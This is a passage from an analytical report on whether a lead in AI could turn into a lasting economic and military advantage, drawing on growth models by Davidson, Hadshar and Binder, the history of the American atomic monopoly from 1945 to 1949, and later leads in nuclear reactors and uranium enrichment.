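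Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world during a lead of a few months. Suppose a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and has nine months before its rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later came to think it somewhat more likely because AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up.

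### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar, describes how growth might reach such speeds. They present it as a rough research note. They define an industrial explosion as rapid growth in physical production, driven by robots that build more and better robots. They expect this growth to start later than rapid progress in AI and to go more slowly at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots.

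At first AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and telling each worker what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output about tenfold, which the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests could happen within a few years.

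That seems optimistic. The best companies are more productive partly because they have better equipment and locations, which advice from an AI can't supply. Twice as many workers would also need more machines. This stage would also help a follower with a large workforce and many factories, since it requires good AI but no advanced robots.

In the next stage, robots would replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. The first starts with the output of American manufacturers in 2022. After subtracting what they bought from other companies, it was worth nearly half the value of their factories and machines. If all of this went into new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years, and running day and night under the direction of AI might shorten that to one. The second method compares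 the cost of a humanoid robot with the wages it would save. It gives a doubling time of about five months, which they raise to roughly a year because new factories cost more than existing ones and are expensive to build quickly.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect, from past data on how costs fall with production, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. After five years and three months, the leader has 512 times as many robots as it started with. A follower that started a year later with the same number has about 45 times as many. The leader had twice as many robots as the follower when the follower started, and now has about 11 times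 as many, although the follower is still one year behind.

Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything and might double in number in days or weeks. The evidence that physical things with brains can reproduce that fast comes from biology, since fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. But neither animal can make steel or computer chips, and nobody knows how to build a machine that reproduces as fast as a rat and can also make everything an economy needs.

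Which country would benefit most from an intelligence explosion depends on what has to improve or expand to produce one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that if better software is enough, the United States would probably be first, and the owners of chips and algorithms would have most of the power. If chip technology also has to improve, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If chip production has to expand as well, China and the Gulf states would have better chances because of their industry and looser regulation.

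### Binder's input-output calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast robot factories could multiply. Damon Binder is a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, with an error of a couple of percentage points.

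Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the full calculation. He takes the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and adds figures on how much equipment each industry owns, how fast it wears out and how many hours a week it runs. He then assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same.

A simple case shows the principle. Suppose a group of robot factories owns $100 of machinery and produces $90 of goods a year. It uses up $30 of materials and electricity and spends $10 on replacing worn-out machines. The remaining $50 can go into new machines, so the group grows by 50 percent a year. In a real economy, the factories also have to produce the right things in the right proportions, because more machines require more steel, and more steel requires more electricity. Binder writes this as a set of equations, one for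 each industry:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's output. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain, called the von Neumann growth rate, and the mix of industries that achieves it. With that mix, construction would rise from 5 to about 20 percent of American output, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent.

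The cost of the robots has little effect on Binder's doubling times. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can work around the clock, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks at a wage of $30 an hour. The table shows how his doubling times, converted to months, change as he adds more realistic assumptions.

| Assumptions (each row adds to the one above) | Plants run as they do now | Plants run as in wartime | Plants never stop |
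|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and AI have a cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

So a doubling time of about a year requires people to reinvest nearly all output. The last row uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save, with illustrative values. Binder also gives a simpler case in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months.

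A country could gain a lead just by saving more. If two countries start with equal output and the same maximum growth rate, but one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. China has long invested a larger share of its output than the United States, so it might have an advantage even if both countries automated at the same time.

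Today's economy can't grow this fast immediately because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of his series, Binder models the transition industry by industry while keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of expensive equipment. Their first doubling takes about four years and their second roughly two more. If plants ran at wartime hours and new ones started work immediately, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but a realistic delay of several months before new plants start work brings it back to about four.

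This supports part of the argument for abundant energy. A country with a lot of spare generating capacity could avoid some of its rival's wait for new power stations. But electricity supply doubles slowly in both countries, so a lead that depends on it would grow slowly in the first few years.

### Fuel, construction time and chips

Metal shortages barely affect Binder's results. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much mining equipment per tonne, but this would slow growth only slightly because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the factories and infrastructure for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

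A growing economy would therefore probably have to run on electricity from other sources. At wartime hours and with projected 2030 costs, Binder finds a doubling time of about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 months for today's energy mix. These figures leave out construction delays and consumption. Four hours of storage also wouldn't supply a solar grid through the night, so the 18-month figure is probably too low.

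Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. If the economy doubles every ten months, the materials in a factory that takes two years to build could have doubled more than twice in other uses. Binder expects robots to work around the clock and finish large plants in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories now take one to two years. An average delay of two years for buildings alone would lengthen Binder's estimate of the wartime doubling time from 11 to 17 months. A single late component could hold up a whole plant, which industry averages don't capture well.

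Chips could be a component of this kind. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory argues that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip production would grow only 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 percent. Production would double in a little over four years instead of five. Robots would add little, because modern chip factories already run almost without people. The factories need more of ASML's machines, which have long lead times. Testing a change is also slow, because a wafer can take months to go through thousands of steps before engineers know whether the change has worked.

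The engineer calls this figure a guess, wrote the essay with a lot of help from an AI model, and gives two very different numbers for how many machines ASML makes. But the physical delays are real, and Binder's tables can't show whether they would slow everything else. His model of the transition has only 71 industries, so a shortage of the most advanced chips could be hidden within a broad category such as electronics.

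How many chips an automated economy would need is very uncertain. Binder estimates that one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers. At that rate, replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 10 million chips, far fewer than the 80 to 160 million that CSIS expects data centres to need by 2030. However, his estimate relies on a comparison with the human brain that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If replacing those workers took a hundred times as many chips, the country would need about a billion, and the speed of chip production would limit everything else.

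### What a two-year head start is worth

After arguing that an automated economy could make more of every kind of weapon than its rivals, Binder writes, "A two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production". This is true if output doubles every year, both countries started at the same size, and the leader has already finished rebuilding its economy. But Binder estimates that energy production can't double even once in the first two years after full automation, so a country with a two-year head start from today's economy would begin with much less than four times its rival's electricity.

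Once both countries are doubling every year, the ratio stays at 4 for as long as their growth rates match. The follower catches up if it grows faster:

years to close the gap = doublings behind ÷ (follower's doublings per year − leader's doublings per year)

Small differences in growth rates matter as much as the head start. If the leader's economy starts at four times the size of the follower's and doubles every 12 months, a follower whose economy doubles every 10 months catches up in ten years. If the follower's economy takes 14 months to double instead, the leader's is about 11 times as large after ten years.

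Those differences could easily favour the follower. In Binder's model, running plants at wartime hours shortens the doubling time from 15 to 11 months, and a government that fears its rival may be more willing to order this. The follower could also reinvest more and buy or copy the latest robots, while the leader still has to use some older ones. The leader would keep growing faster if it could prevent copying and its technology kept improving. Binder finds similar maximum growth rates in other rich countries, so the structure of American industry doesn't seem to give the United States an advantage over them.

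Over ten years, though, the leader's output would grow about a thousandfold, far more than Binder's assumptions about resources can support. The leader would probably hit some limit before then. It would also outproduce the follower for most of that time and could use its advantage before the follower caught up.

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Estimates like his are made by multiplying the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the percentage it saves on that work. If AI takes over 5 percent of the work in the economy and makes it 15 percent cheaper, the total saving is 0.75 percent.

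Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. In his view, economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be true but is a claim about technology. The objection is fair to this estimate, which isn't meant to describe an economy without workers. However, economists have other reasons to expect slower growth that would still apply if AI became much better.

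One objection is that some work may always need people. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services that are hard to automate, which slows GDP growth. Economists call this cost disease. Binder replies that a shortage of babysitters or singers doesn't stop robots from making steel. This is a good answer when estimating how many drones or power stations a country can build, and it is why he doesn't convert his results into GDP.

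That answer is weaker if the factories themselves still need people. Binder calculates that if one task in twenty still needed humans, workers could move into it from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects that AI would have learned the last tasks by then. If it hadn't, the limit would depend on population. A country with four times as many equally productive workers could eventually produce four times as much as its rival, even if the rival had automated first.

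Another objection is that new ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before. This wouldn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology. It would affect Davidson's more, because growth in his model accelerates only while technology keeps improving quickly. If progress slowed enough, growth would become exponential and the ratio of the leader's economy to its rivals' would stop rising.

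Growth also depends on demand for all this production. People who already have more than they can use may prefer consuming or resting to building more factories. Binder admits he has no reliable way to predict how much a rapidly growing economy would reinvest. He suggests an arms race would push reinvestment very high, so the fastest growth may depend on the same rivalry whose outcome people are trying to predict. Governments could also slow growth by regulating robots, but Binder thinks a ban would fail because the countries that refused to join would become much richer.

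Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is, according to the person who posted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), to the EA Forum. His calculation starts when AI can do all the work, but humanity had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. The calculation can't predict when AI will reach that point or which country will get there first. It also leaves out foreign trade, so it can't show how much a rival would gain by buying the leader's machines. Davidson does consider trade and copying, but he has to guess how fast copying would be, and a different guess could change who ends up ahead.

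## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Davidson had to guess how quickly a rival would copy the leader's technology, but for the atomic bomb the interval is known. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949. In those years the American government tried, with limited success in each case, to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union, to predict when the Soviets would get a bomb, and to gain something politically from the monopoly.

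### Cornering the world's uranium

Both ways of making an atomic bomb start with natural uranium. One is to separate out the uranium-235, which can explode in a chain reaction but makes up less than 1 percent of the uranium, and this takes enormous factories. The other is to put natural uranium into a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), saw that a country without uranium could do neither.

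The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Groves tried to gain control of the world's uranium. His staff went through tens of thousands of documents to locate it and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to the uranium. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

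Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter of 3 December, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin's history of the American forecasts, overstates this as 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine at a profit, the British Empire had 60 percent and Sweden the rest. Of those that a government might mine in ten years or more regardless of expense, the Trust had 35 percent, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves saw no possibility of complete control, but he thought the Soviet Union could use its own ore only if "costs of production are completely disregarded".

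Stalin disregarded them. He told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to spare no expense, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). At first this didn't help much, because the Soviet Union had hardly looked for uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, writes that the secret police took over the Central Asian mines in 1944 and made prisoners work in them, but counted only 430 tons of ore in the spring of 1945. Even at the best grade Mellor gives for one of those mines, this ore would contain less than 20 tons of uranium oxide, while the American plutonium programme used about 500 tons of uranium.

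The Soviet army's advance into Europe gave the Soviet atomic project the uranium it needed. In 1945 Soviet physicists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved a year on their first experimental reactor. The next year, prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe, and by 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough for production on an industrial scale. According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way in 1951, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe.

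The Americans had anticipated some of this. Their troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over to the Soviet army, and Groves had bombers destroy a German plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. The plant's leading expert, Nikolaus Riehl, then went to the Soviet Union and helped produce the metal there.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long all this delayed the Soviet project. Gordin writes that the shortage of uranium hampered it significantly. Kurchatov finished the bomb two years after the 1947 date he had first promised, but he also had trouble producing plutonium. Since a hundred tons of oxide saved a year on one reactor, the Trust may well have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or so. The Trust could never have stopped the bomb, because the world has too much low-grade uranium for anyone to control it all.

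### What the spies were worth

Soviet agents began sending atomic secrets to Moscow in the autumn of 1941, four years before the first atomic test. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Nobody acted on the report until 1942.

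Later reports had more effect. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists the most important. In March 1943 the Soviet project learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. It worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The first Soviet bomb used the same design. Yulii Khariton, who led its design, later told Holloway that they had copied the Americans because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

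The American government also published a good deal about its atomic program. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, which described reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stop a reactor from working. Officials removed it from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and concluded that the missing sentence must be important.

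By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, gives this figure, as does Ord. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same estimate for Fuchs alone in a November 1950 interview, reported in a newspaper article headlined *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. A summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a vaguer estimate of months or even years.

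One way to check these estimates is to ask what the Soviet Union would have done without the implosion design. It could have used highly enriched uranium in a much simpler bomb, but it had none until 1951. So if its scientists hadn't worked out implosion themselves, the first Soviet bomb would have come about two years later. But they might have had time to work it out, since they had to wait for plutonium anyway. Spying could save time only on problems that were holding up the project, and in 1945 the most urgent of these was a lack of uranium.

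The secrets were also more useful to the Soviet Union than to most countries, because it had physicists who could use them. Khariton and a colleague had already calculated in 1941 that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Holloway thinks such physicists could have built one without stolen information, but more slowly. This fits Abramovitz's account of which countries catch up quickly.

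### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials and scientists made many predictions about when the monopoly would end. The table lists the most important ones Gordin collected, with periods such as "six years" converted to dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
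| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Only Vandenberg predicted a Soviet atomic bomb too early, and within six months he had revised his estimate to up to five years. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

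Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the monopoly to last longer, and so made larger errors. Groves knew more than anyone. He specialised in large construction projects and had seen how much industry a bomb required. He therefore thought industry was the hard part, and doubted that the Soviet Union could manage it while in ruins. He also knew about the uranium purchases, which were secret from most other forecasters. Physicists such as Szilard and Bethe thought the hard part was the physics, and they respected the Soviet physicists they had met before the war.

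Groves had little of the secret information about the Soviet Union that would have corrected his forecast. The United States had no agents there. He knew something about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project but doesn't seem to have allowed for it. CIA officers had discovered that a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was making very pure calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal, but Burr writes that the agency's analysts failed to consider this in their forecasts.

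Gordin thinks the physicists came closer than Groves because Stalin overcame by force the obstacles they had ignored, not because they understood the problem better. Those obstacles, which Groves had expected, did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But Groves was thinking of a normal economy, and Stalin could starve civilian industry, seize factories in Eastern Europe and send prisoners to the mines.

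The forecasts were also vague. Few people specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America, and "five years" was still a common answer several years after 1945. Kurchatov, who knew what he was trying to build, made the opposite error and was too optimistic when he promised a bomb in 1947.

Because of these errors, the American government expected its monopoly to last until 1953, so it had less reason to hurry to build up its arsenal or make a deal.

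### How many bombs there were

The Department of Energy (1993) released the official figures for the American stockpile:

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Built that year | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

In September 1945, American air force planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and preferably 466. The United States did not have even the minimum until the last year of its monopoly.

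The air force couldn't have used most of these weapons at short notice. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, about 60 bombers could carry atomic bombs by late 1948. Their crews would have needed five or six days to collect the bombs and fly to a forward base. The air force had also shrunk from 230 groups to 55 after the war, and commanders considered only two of those ready to fight.

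### What the monopoly got the United States

Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would put political pressure on the Soviet Union. Stalin expected this and decided to show that it wouldn't work. In Holloway's account, Soviet policy after Hiroshima gave priority to building a bomb as quickly as possible and denying the United States any diplomatic gain from having one. Stalin told Molotov, his foreign minister, that if the Western powers thought they could intimidate him, they would only keep trying. The monopoly may therefore have made him less willing to compromise.

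The most serious confrontation came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States had dozens of atomic bombs by the end of that year and the Soviet Union had none, but Stalin kept up the blockade for almost eleven months. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. In July his defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to put the bombs under military control, and Truman refused. A CrimeReads account of the dispute says that Truman absolutely did not want anyone to use the bomb again. The Western powers instead supplied the city by air, making nearly 280,000 flights. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, but the airlift continued until September to build up reserves.

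The bomb failed to compel Stalin to do anything here, but it may have deterred him from going further. He never ordered his forces to shoot down the supply planes. Burr also writes that the Soviet test emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which suggests that the American monopoly had made him more cautious. But the Communist victory in China in October 1949 would also have made him more confident. Stalin had good reasons to avoid a war even without the American bomb, since the Second World War had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. One crisis can't settle how well nuclear threats work, which would take statistics on many crises.

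The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for a permanent agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could inspect any country and punish violators without a great-power veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed by the end of the year.

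Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that any one of several causes would have been enough to make Baruch's plan fail. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. The plan is the closest precedent for the deal that Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could offer China. But that deal depends on the follower seeing that it can't win, and in 1946 Stalin expected to have a bomb the next year.

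### Preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it had a bomb. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any country's ability to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. John von Neumann favoured attacking. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make Stalin accept international control.

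Truman's government never adopted the idea. Its most direct answer is in NSC 68, a strategy paper from April 1950, after the Soviet test. The paper argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also argued that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop Soviet troops from occupying most of Europe and Asia.

The armed forces had reached a similar conclusion while the monopoly lasted. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. An attack on the bomb project alone would have been hard to target because the Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union and so had little idea where all the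 mines, reactors and laboratories were.

### Could a bigger arsenal have been decisive?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the United States might have turned its monopoly into lasting control of the world by building up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatening to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. It would have carried out the threat if necessary. On this view, the monopoly achieved so little because Americans didn't try very hard to exploit it.

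The stockpile figures partly support this. American factories built 4 bombs in 1947 and 264 in 1950. At the 1950 rate, they would have built more than a thousand from 1946 to 1949. Part of the increase came from better technology that the Americans might have developed sooner. A design they tested in the spring of 1948 increased the yield from the same amount of nuclear material by 75 percent, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. They used it in the first mass-produced bomb, which went into production in March 1949.

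A thousand bombs may not have been enough. Holloway saw a report on a later study from the main Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war in 1953 with the roughly 1,000 fission bombs it had then. But by then the Soviet Union had stronger air defences and some bombs of its own, so an attack on that scale would have met less resistance in 1949. The Soviet government might also have given in without a war if it had believed the threat.

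Even if the United States had had a thousand bombs, the Soviet army would still have been in the middle of Europe. The United States would also have had to repeat the threat to each new country that became able to build a bomb, for as long as it wanted a monopoly. Bostrom's strategy might have worked for a government prepared to kill millions of people in peacetime, but Truman's government was not. Whether a state uses its advantage depends on what its leaders are willing to do as well as on how many weapons they have.

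### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test pushed the United States to seek a new lead. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Fuchs had confessed four days earlier, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and he had already told the Soviet Union about early American ideas for the weapon. These ideas led Soviet officials to set up two research groups in 1948, but they gave the project priority only after American newspapers reported Truman's decision. Stalin signed the orders within weeks.

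How long the second lead lasted depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States set off a ten-megaton device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a 0.4-megaton bomb that got some of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955, three years after the American test. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists worked out that design without help from spies.

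The American lead in numbers of weapons lasted much longer than the monopoly. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States for most of the 1950s. According to the Russian study, the American arsenal of 1957 could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. The United States did not have enough bombs to be sure of winning until after its monopoly had ended, by which time the Soviet Union could strike back.

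### How far the comparison with AI goes

The atomic monopoly resembles a lead in AI in that the United States controlled a scarce input, while the Soviet Union had excellent scientists, good spies and a government that would spend almost any amount. Electricity, like uranium, is a weak chokepoint because a determined state can get more of it at home if it ignores the cost. Advanced chips are a stronger chokepoint because a country without ASML's machines has to learn to build them, whereas Soviet prospectors could find new uranium. Today's export controls on chips could therefore hold back a rival for longer than Groves's uranium purchases did.

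Spying would probably help a follower in AI at least as much as it helped the Soviet Union build the bomb. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would get the key ideas within about two months to two years. The Soviet Union still needed hundreds of thousands of workers after it had the design of the bomb, whereas a state that stole a trained AI model could use it at once if it had enough chips and power.

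The end of an AI monopoly would be harder to detect than the end of the atomic one. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within five days, and the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that nothing similar would reveal a rival's first superintelligence. The end of an AI monopoly should also be harder to predict. In 1945 Americans were trying to predict when one country would do something they had already done themselves, and most of them got the date wrong.

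A lead in AI might be easier to use than the atomic monopoly was. The United States needed four years to build 170 bombs, but a developer can copy a finished model as many times as its computers allow. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which improving AI stops being valuable. The Soviet Union could deter the United States with a few dozen bombs despite being far behind, but a country with older AI might not be able to deter a rival with newer AI unless it also had nuclear weapons that the rival couldn't find or disable.

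The largest difference between atomic bombs and AI is that a bomb does not help to build more bombs. The 170 weapons in the stockpile in 1949 did not speed up production in 1950, which rose because engineers had better designs and could mass-produce them. If AI can design better chips and run factories that build power stations, the leading state's output would increase its capacity to produce more, and a four-year lead would be worth far more than it was to Truman.

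## Reactors, steam, jet engines and solar panels: how other leads lasted or ended

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Leads in civilian industries and in very complicated weapons have often lasted longer. Some also came closer to the loop that people expect from AI, in which a country uses energy to make machines that help it produce more energy. The cases are American nuclear power stations, British coal and steam, American stealth fighters, and solar panels, where the lead has passed from one country to another. The important questions in each case are how long a rival took to match the leader, what the leader gained from being ahead, and why the lead lasted or ended.

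### American power reactors

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to turn a generator. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both as the moderator and to carry away the heat. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs uranium enriched from the natural 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 3 to 5 percent. Graphite and heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. Britain and France, which could enrich very little uranium in the 1950s, started with gas-cooled graphite reactors, while Canada chose heavy water.

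Almost all reactors built today use light water. In the 1950s, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain opened a gas-cooled power station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before the first American nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) uses Arthur's theory of lock-in to argue that light water won largely because Americans adopted it early and spent heavily on developing it, although many considered other designs better. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose one cooled by pressurised water. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, a version of the naval reactor was closest to being ready. Engineers learned from each new plant, while most of the alternatives remained experiments.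 In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light-water plants at low fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Electricity companies took the prices as a sign that nuclear power was cheap and ordered dozens more.

Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors the world standard. France sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors "completely dominated the world market", according to the historians Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Only the Canadian heavy-water reactor was still a possible competitor.

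It's hard to say whether light water beat a better design, because nobody built the others in comparable numbers. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors give little reason to think it did. Construction of one of them, Dungeness B, began in 1965, and it didn't supply electricity until 1983. But the case for lock-in requires only that light water's early lead made it very difficult to displace, even if no rival design was better.

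Light-water reactors remained dominant after the American companies that first sold them lost their lead. Westinghouse and General Electric sold licences to foreign manufacturers, which eventually built reactors without needing the licences. The German company KWU was exporting its own light-water reactors by the mid-1970s. Framatome in France started with a Westinghouse licence and no longer needed it by the early 1980s, by which time it was building dozens of reactors at home. The Soviet Union developed its own light-water design and had a reactor of that type in a power station by 1964. South Korea acquired American technology in the 1980s and in 2009 beat American and French competitors to an order for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The American lead lasted some 15 to 20 years, but the American technology has dominated for half a century. Stephenson's railway gauge similarly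 outlived Britain's lead in railways.

### From selling enriched uranium to buying it

For a time the Americans had more power over reactor fuel than over reactors. They had built three huge enrichment plants for the bomb programme, and until the early 1970s these supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for power stations outside the communist countries. Customers had to accept conditions, such as inspections and limits on extracting plutonium from used fuel. In the mid-1970s American officials told South Korea that its reactor purchases were at risk if it bought a plutonium extraction plant from France. South Korea dropped the purchase, but it also depended on American troops for its defence, so the threat to its reactors may not have been decisive.

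The same kind of pressure failed once there was another seller. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and the United States later withheld fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur. In 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead.

American policy had helped create these other sellers. In 1974 the government stopped accepting new enrichment contracts because its plants were fully booked, which showed foreign customers the risk of relying on one supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands already had a joint company, Urenco, and France was leading another group, Eurodif. The Soviet Union had also begun selling enrichment to Western Europe. Within about ten years, an electricity company could choose among all of these.

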